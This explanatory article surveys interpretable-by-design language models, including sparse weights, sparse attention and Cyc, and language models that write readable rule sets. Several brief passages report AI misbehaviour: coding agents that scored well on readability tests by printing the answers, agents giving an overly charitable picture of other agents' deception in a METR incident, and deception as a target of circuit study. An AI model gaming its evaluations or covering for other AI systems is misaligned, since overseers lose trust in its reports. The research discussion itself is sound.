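Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two kinds of mistake, then produced both. Stray brackets in a comment made the model close a flat list twice. Long nested lists made the unpruned model close them only once, and also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

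Predictions like these are better evidence for an account of how the model counts than the size of the circuit is. A false account could fit the examples that suggested it, but it would be unlikely to predict new mistakes.

The description is still incomplete. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simple version leaves out other components with 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues removed some of these components by hand because they seemed redundant. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance, though they are more optimistic about the circuit for quotation marks.

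### The price of removing connections

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same loss on the training text. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, and the similar loss indicates that this was not because the sparse model had learned less.

For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves predictions and shrinks circuits, because training has more places to put each connection. More training text also improves predictions but generally makes the circuits larger.

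The trend has not continued in large models. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still reported this limit in 2026. Steerling, by comparison, has 8 billion parameters.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips are fastest when they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while all the other units together perform about 60 trillion. The zeros also save less work in training than they could, because the program still calculates an adjustment for every weight.

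Better software could make sparse networks more efficient, but Gao and colleagues conclude that they are "unlikely to ever approach the efficiency of dense networks". They consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way, or to interpret an existing one fully. OpenAI calls the research "a very ambitious bet". The researchers would like to build a series of sparse models, up to the ability of GPT-3 (OpenAI's leading model in 2020), and look in them for patterns that larger models may share.

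### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with "bridges", which translate the activations of one into those of the other before every attention and feed-forward layer. The training rewarded good predictions even when the computation started in one model and finished in the other.

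In one test, the dense model read a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. In another test, changing a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

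A bridged model gives up part of the advantage of interpretability by construction. People read the sparse model while the dense model produces the answers, so the explanation is post hoc and may be wrong wherever the two models differ. It could still help with a narrow question. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on examples of a behaviour such as deception, which would take less work than explaining everything a frontier model does.

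### Are the pruned circuits faithful?

A small circuit that performs a task well may still work differently from the full model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet the strictest test of faithfulness, in which researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes on ordinary text, not just its average.

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiments using models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, and the difference was clear on two of three tasks. The circuits also looked interpretable. The researcher then found four reasons to distrust the pruning.

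In the most striking case, pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task. The original task was to follow a name with the right pronoun, "he" or "she". The altered version replaced "he" with "is" and "she" with "when", a rule the model had no reason to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed the rule with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the original task. It had in effect built a new mechanism by choosing which parts of the model to delete.

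Some circuits also lacked steps that the full model used. For example, one attention head focused on the name in the full model but gave every token equal weight in the pruned version. The circuit worked only because it had kept channels that respond to little except names.

Pruning could also change the meaning of individual nodes. One node was positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names after pruning. Another identified questions in the pruned model but not in the full one.

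Some circuits behaved differently from the model on new examples. In a sentence such as "when Leo fell, Mia helped", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. The pruning used only sentences with names of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name or by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it cannot have relied on the second name in this way. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

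These results show that a small, accurate circuit need not reveal how the model works. The fault lies in the pruning, so the results do not refute sparse training. They also do not show that the circuits for quotation marks and brackets are wrong. The replication set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average, which usually gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. With averages, even the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had also checked their circuits in other ways, including by testing for mistakes predicted from the circuits.

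The main comparison is less reliable because the 16-fold difference in size comes from the same kind of pruning. A fairer test would prune sparse and dense models with a method that penalises unfaithful circuits and see whether the difference remains. One proposal is to delete many combinations of the unused nodes, including some chosen to make the circuit fail, so that a circuit cannot depend on one particular set of deletions.

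### Describing one weight at a time

A July 2026 study examined when each weight matters instead of pruning the model. The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program describing those places, for example "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

The researchers tested a description by restoring the weight only where the description was true. The description passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%, and the description applied to no more than half of the text. They then repeated the test on ten samples of new text.

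In two sparse models, one of them from Gao and colleagues, between 12% and 31% of the nonzero weights had a short description that passed reliably, compared with almost none in two dense models. This comparison supports sparse training and doesn't rely on circuits found by pruning.

The descriptions can also be more precise than a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, and others matter for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

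Most of the weights still had no reliable description. The share varies by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, although the sparse models did better every time. Nearly all the descriptions concern a token and its immediate neighbours, and none tracks a condition such as being inside an open string. They explain when a weight matters, but not what the model does with it. Even with a description of every weight in the bracket circuit, a reader would still have to work out that the weights together calculate an average.

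### Sparse features instead of sparse weights

Mack and colleagues limit the number of active features instead of the number of weights, which suits current hardware better. Before each feed-forward layer, their ParityTransformer rewrites the hidden state as a sum of a few features from a very large fixed list. The feed-forward layer receives only this sum, so it cannot use information outside the selected features. Steerling does not guarantee this, because its residual can affect any answer.

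Storing a long list of features for every layer would take too much memory: it would increase a comparable model from 1.3 billion parameters to 14.2 billion. The model instead calculates each feature's pattern from the feature's number, written in binary. Each entry of the pattern depends on a fixed selection of the binary digits. The entry is positive if the selection contains an even number of 1s and negative if it contains an odd number. Feature 5 is 101 in binary, so an entry that depends on the first and last digits is positive, and one that depends only on the first is negative.

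The patterns have no meaning in advance. During training, the rest of the network learns to use them, and people have to work out afterwards what each one represents.

The largest ParityTransformer has 1.3 billion parameters and reached a loss of 2.808 after training on 20 billion tokens of text. An ordinary model of the same size reached 2.828 after only 3 billion tokens. The ParityTransformer also takes longer to process each token. Mack and colleagues estimate that training a ParityTransformer takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary model of similar ability, which is far less than training with sparse weights takes.

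On three known tasks, changing a model's answer took fewer edits to the ParityTransformer's features than to the features that sparse autoencoders found in ordinary models. The ParityTransformer's features also almost never showed absorption, a fault in which a general feature such as "begins with S" stays off for certain words because a more specific feature has replaced it. But they scored lower than the autoencoder features when a language model tried to describe them, so features that control the computation well are not always the easiest to name.

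Attention is exempt from the restriction and still reads the full hidden state. When Mack and colleagues placed the same kind of bottleneck before the attention layers, the loss was similar but the features were harder to interpret.

### Two ways to make attention readable

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces all attention with channels that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is controlled by a prototype, which is a learned list of numbers. A token writes mostly to the channels whose prototypes it resembles, and later tokens read from them in a similar way. Each channel holds a running average in which older information fades at that channel's own rate, so some channels carry recent details and others carry the general subject.

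Because all information between tokens has to pass through 32 channels, training tends to give each channel a distinct subject. One prototype responded to words about women. Disabling it lowered the probability of "women" in suitable sentences by 3.1% on average and by up to 16.6%, while predictions overall hardly changed.

The channels are still far from having one meaning each. A language model examined the passages that activated each prototype most strongly and counted an average of 3.9 unrelated themes. The average was 4.3 to 4.7 for features that a sparse autoencoder found in an ordinary transformer, and 5.0 for that transformer's attention heads.

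The design also makes predictions less accurate. In the largest test, with 12 layers, the Prototype Transformer had a perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for an ordinary transformer. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability a model assigns to the correct token, so these figures correspond to probabilities of 3.4% and 3.9%. In smaller models, the Prototype Transformer's perplexity rose slightly when the context grew from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary transformer's fell. Yordanov and colleagues attribute the rise to the limited capacity of the channels.

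Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with a trained model and remove most of its attention links. They add a gate to every link between two tokens and train the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its loss below a set limit. Training increases the pressure to close gates when the loss is under the limit and reduces it when the loss goes over.

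The 7-billion-parameter model OLMo kept 0.44% of its attention links, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.287. In a 512-token text, each attention head then has an average of one or two links per token. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.501.

Explanations became shorter as a result. In one test, GPT-2 had to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence. In the original model, 61 attention heads were needed to account for 90% of its preference for the right letter, compared with 9 in the sparse one. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. Draye and colleagues ranked the parts by their individual effects instead of training a set of switches to select them, which leaves less freedom to assemble a new mechanism. But they reported results from whichever way of disabling parts gave the smallest circuits.

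The losses in this table are comparable only within a row, because the models used different text and tokens:

| Design | Largest model | Result against an ordinary model | Cost | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Similar loss | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | Small circuits for simple tasks, and some single weights |
| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion parameters | Loss of 2.808 against 2.828 | 8 to 14 times the training cost | Features entering each feed-forward layer |
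| Prototype Transformer | 12 layers, 512 numbers in the hidden state | Perplexity of 29.5 against 25.8 | 2 to 3 times slower to train on the same hardware | Channels between tokens |
| Sparse attention | 7 billion parameters | Loss of 2.287 against 2.24 | Further training of a finished model | Links between tokens |

Of these designs, Draye and colleagues' has reached the largest size, but it also leaves the most of the model uninterpreted. It makes only the attention sparse, so the weights and the feed-forward layers remain as dense as before. In their small model for adding two-digit numbers, sparse attention lets a reader see the model collect the two digits it has to add, and then the carried 1 if there is one. But the addition itself happens in a dense feed-forward layer, where the links show which digits went in but not how the model combined them.

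## Whether a general-purpose system can be small enough to understand

The language models built from few connections are readable only at small sizes, with tens of millions of nonzero weights at most. Better methods may raise that limit, but a more general argument holds that no general-purpose model can ever be readable as a whole:

1. A system with broad abilities needs a great deal of stored knowledge.
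2. Any complete and faithful description of the system must contain that knowledge.
3. A person can hold only a little in mind at once.
4. Therefore nobody can take in a complete and faithful description of a general-purpose system.

### Testing the premises

Broad ability needs a lot of knowledge, but a system doesn't have to store all of it. Cyc, a handwritten collection of common-sense statements, gets most of its specific facts from databases and the internet. Even so, Lenat and Marcus (2023) report in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that Cyc stores tens of millions of general rules.

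A counting argument supports the second premise. Suppose a system can correctly answer n unrelated yes-or-no questions. There are 2^n possible sets of answers, but only 2^n − 1 descriptions shorter than n bits, so some sets of answers have no shorter description. A billion unrelated facts therefore need about a billion bits in any language.

However, most facts are related, and a good description can use this to state them more briefly. Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc would need about 100 million rules to record which of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing are distinct, for example that no moose is a mouse. Cyc's builders instead gave it the standard biological classification and one rule that treats two groups as separate unless one belongs to the other. The premise applies only to the knowledge that remains after facts are condensed in this way, and nobody knows how much that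 is for a general-purpose system.

People can partly make up for limited memory by taking notes and sharing the work. One person reading a statement every ten seconds would finish 10 million in about 14 working years, and a team could finish much sooner. But reading the statements separately would not show which ones interact, and 10 million statements form about 50 trillion pairs to check.

The conclusion therefore holds for any system that still takes millions of separate statements to describe after the best possible compression, but it rules out only a guarantee about the whole model.

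### A tree with a billion clear leaves

Suppose a decision tree can answer any question well. It has a billion leaves, and the test at each branch is written in plain words. If the tree is balanced, each answer takes 30 steps, which anyone can follow in a few minutes. But reading every leaf at one per second would take 32 years.

This tree keeps the part-by-part guarantee but loses the whole-model guarantee. The tree is more readable than a model with only an interface guarantee, because no part of its computation is hidden. But a reader could not be sure that it never refuses a loan because of the applicant's surname. If 100,000 of the leaves had this fault, a reader who checked 1,000 leaves at random would have about a 10% chance of finding a faulty one.

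### A tiny circuit can need an enormous tree

The tree might also be computing something very simple. The parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs 2^n leaves to compute it.

To prove this, suppose an input reaches a leaf before the tree has tested all of its bits. Flipping an untested bit does not affect any test on the path, so the new input reaches the same leaf and gets the same answer. But flipping one bit always changes the parity, so one of the two answers is wrong. A correct tree must therefore test all n bits before it answers. Any two inputs differ in at least one bit, so they must end at different leaves. There are 2^n inputs, so the tree has at least 2^n leaves.

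A decision tree that checks whether a string of 30 bits contains an odd number of 1s needs 1,073,741,824 leaves. A circuit can do the same job with a chain of 29 gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. Someone could read thousands of the tree's leaves and understand each one without ever noticing what the tree as a whole computes.

A model's size is therefore a poor measure of how much there is to understand, and a huge model could in principle have a short, complete description. Most functions, however, have no short description. Of all the yes-or-no functions of 30 bits, fewer than one in 500,000 can be described in at least 20 fewer bits than its full table of a billion answers. General knowledge must lie somewhere between parity and a random table, because some of it, such as biological classification, compresses well, while other parts, such as a list of capital cities,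 do not.

### Questions that a computer can answer

A computer can search a model that is too large for a person to read, but some searches take too long even for a computer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) works out how hard it is to answer four questions about a model's prediction. It compares linear models, neural networks and decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that separate branches can rejoin. All the models' inputs and outputs are yes or no.

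| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse the answer? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle the answer, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles the answer? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
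| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a yes? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Easy" means the time needed grows polynomially with the size of the model. For the other entries, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, and researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

A linear model makes the first question easy because its inputs act separately. Suppose a lender refuses a loan at 6 points or more, and an applicant meets conditions worth 5, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 11. The program removes the largest first. Removing the 5 points leaves 6, which is still a refusal. Removing the 3 points as well leaves 3, so the applicant needs two changes to avoid refusal.

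These results broadly support the usual view that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, but some questions are hard even for these simpler models. Finding the shortest sufficient reason for a decision tree's prediction is NP-complete, although the path to that prediction is easy to follow. Counting is hard for linear models in general, but manageable when the weights are small whole numbers, as in a scoring system.

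Barceló and colleagues say they analysed only worst cases and explanations of single predictions, and they do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. Their comparison also measures time relative to the model's size, which can make a large tree seem easier to interpret than it is. Neural networks can simulate any circuit, so a small one can compute the parity of 30 bits. Trying all billion or so inputs on that network takes exponential time, but is roughly as much work as visiting every leaf of the equivalent tree once.

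### Cyc

The longest attempt to write general knowledge in readable statements is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984 to record the common sense that encyclopedias leave out. Cyc's knowledge includes the facts that an apple falls if you let go of it and is not bigger than a person, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016).

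To find such knowledge, Cyc's staff studied ordinary sentences and asked what a reader had to know to understand them. For example, someone who reads that a horse was led into a barn while "its head" was wet knows the head is the horse's because barns don't have heads. The staff then looked for the most general version of this knowledge that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads", and wrote it in formal logic.

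*CYC*, a 1990s account of the project, reports about a million handmade statements after 100 person-years of work. By 2023 there were tens of millions of statements, after 2,000 person-years and about $200 million in spending. If the total was 25 million, the staff had added about 12,500 statements per person-year, only slightly more than the 10,000 of the early years. Lenat and Marcus say that larger teams generally got less done in total.

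Cyc can explain its conclusions by listing every step of the argument and the origin of every rule. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, a parent watches their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the parent is smiling. The answer follows from simple rules: people love their children, a loved one's achievement makes people happy, and happy people smile.

These arguments can run to a hundred steps, and most of the rules are only usually true. If each step were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would be right only 37% of the time, so a reader could check every step and still accept a false conclusion.

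General methods for reasoning in Cyc's logic are also extremely slow, because the logic is rich enough to express sentences such as "Jane believes that Iran plans to…". Cyc's builders therefore added special-purpose programs, each with a fast method for one kind of problem, such as solving quadratic equations or checking whether one place is inside another. There were 20 of these programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The general reasoning program failed to finish in time on more than a million queries in a row, and the team quietly switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper.

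Lenat expected Cyc to eventually know enough to learn by reading on its own, but it never became a general intelligence. Its makers declared it ready for commercial work in 2016. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well it reasons, because it has no record on public benchmarks.

Cyc may be limited partly because writing knowledge by hand is too slow. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but considers logic alone too narrow a framework for describing the world. Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into statements. Lenat and Marcus concede that even English may not be able to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, argues that machines still need some way to represent common sense and reason about it, and his paper with Lenat proposes combining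 Cyc's approach with language models.

If Cyc's main problem was that writing statements was slow, a language model could now draft them far faster, and the result would be a readable but enormous system. If much of general ability cannot be put into statements, a general-purpose system cannot have even the part-by-part guarantee. Cyc's history does not settle which explanation is right, but it suggests that tens of millions of readable statements are not enough.

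### Understanding parts on demand

One reply to the size argument is that nobody holds a large computer program in mind either, yet engineers maintain such programs. They can use a sorting function knowing only what goes in and what comes out, and they read its code only if something goes wrong. This has worked for software for decades, although serious bugs can remain for years.

There is less evidence that neural networks can be understood one part at a time than there is for software. Programmers deliberately divide software into parts, but training does not divide a network this way. Even in OpenAI's weight-sparse models, the small circuit that closes quotation marks is not a separate unit like a sorting function, because its main parts have dozens of connections that the circuit does not use.

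A second reply is that machines can read the models and report to people. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could answer questions about a fitted model, such as what it would predict for a certain input, from its printed form alone. The language model passed 69% of the tests for a linear regression, 49% for an Explainable Boosting Machine and 17% for TabPFN, the tabular foundation model. Machines can therefore read small models fairly well, but models with long printouts scored worst, so machine readers have trouble with size too.

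People also need a reason to trust a machine's summary. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, cite the evaluation group METR's investigation of a hacking incident, in which AI agents gave an "overly charitable picture" of other agents' reasoning and deception. Such a summary is a post-hoc explanation and needs the same tests as any other. It is most useful if it makes predictions that people can check.

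A third reply is that people may only need to understand a few important behaviours. The best evidence comes from the circuits in Gao and colleagues' sparse models. One circuit uses two attention heads to track whether a Python variable holds a set or a string. The first head copies the variable's name to the place where the code created the set. When the name appears again later, the second head uses it to find that place and copies back the information that the variable is a set. A reader can understand this circuit without knowing anything else about the model.

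This approach suits questions about how a model does something, but it is much weaker for showing that a model never does something, such as deceiving its users. A complete account of one circuit for deception would not rule out another. Barez and colleagues also warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

### Opaque models that write readable ones

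An opaque general-purpose model can also produce a small, readable model for each task. People can then inspect the small model and use it without the large one.

Kumar and colleagues built a system of this kind called CLIPPER. It shows a language model up to 100 labelled examples and asks for one rule in Python. A separate program tests the rule on all the training examples and gives it the weight

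α = ½ log(p / q)

where p is the share of the examples that the rule covers correctly and q is the share that it covers wrongly, with a small constant added to both. If p is 30% and q is 10%, the weight is 0.55. The program then makes the wrongly covered examples count for more, draws a new sample and asks for another rule. To classify a new case, the finished model adds up the weights of the rules that apply and a default weight that favours "no". It predicts "yes" if the total is above zero.

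Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER, a method from 1999 that combines rules in the same way but finds them by ordinary search. These are average accuracies on new examples:

| Data | Training examples | CLIPPER | SLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tables | 100 | 75.2% | 73.8% |
| Seven tables | 600 | 77.2% | 77.6% |
| Seven tables | 2,000 | 77.8% | 78.7% |
| Five sets of short texts | 50 | 70.7% | 65.8% |
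| Five sets of short texts | 750 | 83.6% | 74.0% |

On the tables, the language model helped only when there were few examples, but giving it some statistics from the full data removed most of its disadvantage. On the texts, it was much better throughout, even though both methods could only test whether certain words were present. CLIPPER's rule sets were also short, with a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules depending on the settings.

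Part of the advantage comes from the language model's knowledge of what the inputs mean. When the researchers replaced input names such as "age" with meaningless labels, the average error on the tables rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. The main comparisons were with other readable models and coding agents, so they do not show whether CLIPPER's rules can match a black box.

Singh and colleagues asked coding agents to invent new kinds of readable model for predicting numbers, then compared the 467 resulting models with 16 existing methods, including black boxes, on 65 tables of data. One invention, HingeEBM, had an average rank of 0.19 on a scale where 0 is best, close to the 0.16 of TabPFN, a black box. It also passed 71% of the readability tests. The tables were small, with at most 1,000 rows and 50 inputs. Language models graded the readability, so people might find the models' printouts harder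 or easier to use than the grades suggest.

The printouts also need checking. HingeEBM prints a simple slope for each input but makes its predictions with a more detailed formula, so the printout is only an approximation. Some other models scored well by printing the answers to the readability tests. An agent rewarded for looking readable may find ways to look readable when it isn't.

Language models can sometimes find short programs that ordinary training misses. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes programs from labelled examples. A separate program then runs them and keeps the one with the fewest errors on held-out examples. With only 200 examples, this method often found the exact rule for variants of parity. Neural networks trained on the same examples commonly fitted them but failed on longer inputs.

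Singhal and colleagues explain why parity is hard for ordinary training. If the answer is the parity of 10 unknown bits out of 100, there are 17 trillion possible rules. In principle, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, which is about 44 in base 2. For a simplified form of gradient training with limited numerical precision, the number of examples grows at least with the square root, which is about 4 million.

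For images and other raw inputs, the language model can write the features instead of the whole program. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) uses chess as an example. A decision tree that tests one square at a time has the same problem as a tree for parity, because any untested square might hold a queen. A tree that can test the difference in value between White's pieces and Black's needs only a few tests to predict the winner much better than chance.

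Poesia and Sampaio's system grows a decision tree by finding the leaf with the most errors, showing a language model the path to that leaf and some of the examples there, and asking it for new features that would separate them. They report that the resulting models are often competitive with neural networks at classifying chess positions, classifying small images and telling AI-written text from human text. The largest model has about 50,000 lines of code, which would take about three and a half working weeks to read at ten seconds a line. In practice, then, its guarantee of interpretability applies to each part rather than to the whole model.

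In all these systems, the language model that writes the code remains opaque. Readers can see that a rule uses a person's age but not why the model suggested it. This opacity matters less than it would for an ordinary explanation, because the rule itself makes the prediction and people can reject the rule before anyone uses it.

The harder limit is task breadth. A bank that sorts thousands of similar messages a day can have a language model write the rules once and then check them. In a test with five kinds of customer request, CLIPPER's rules were right 92% of the time after 200 training examples. But a chatbot's users may ask for a poem, a diagnosis or a legal argument, and nobody has a short program for any of these. In every system tested so far, the opaque model still has to work out what the user wants and decide which program to write.
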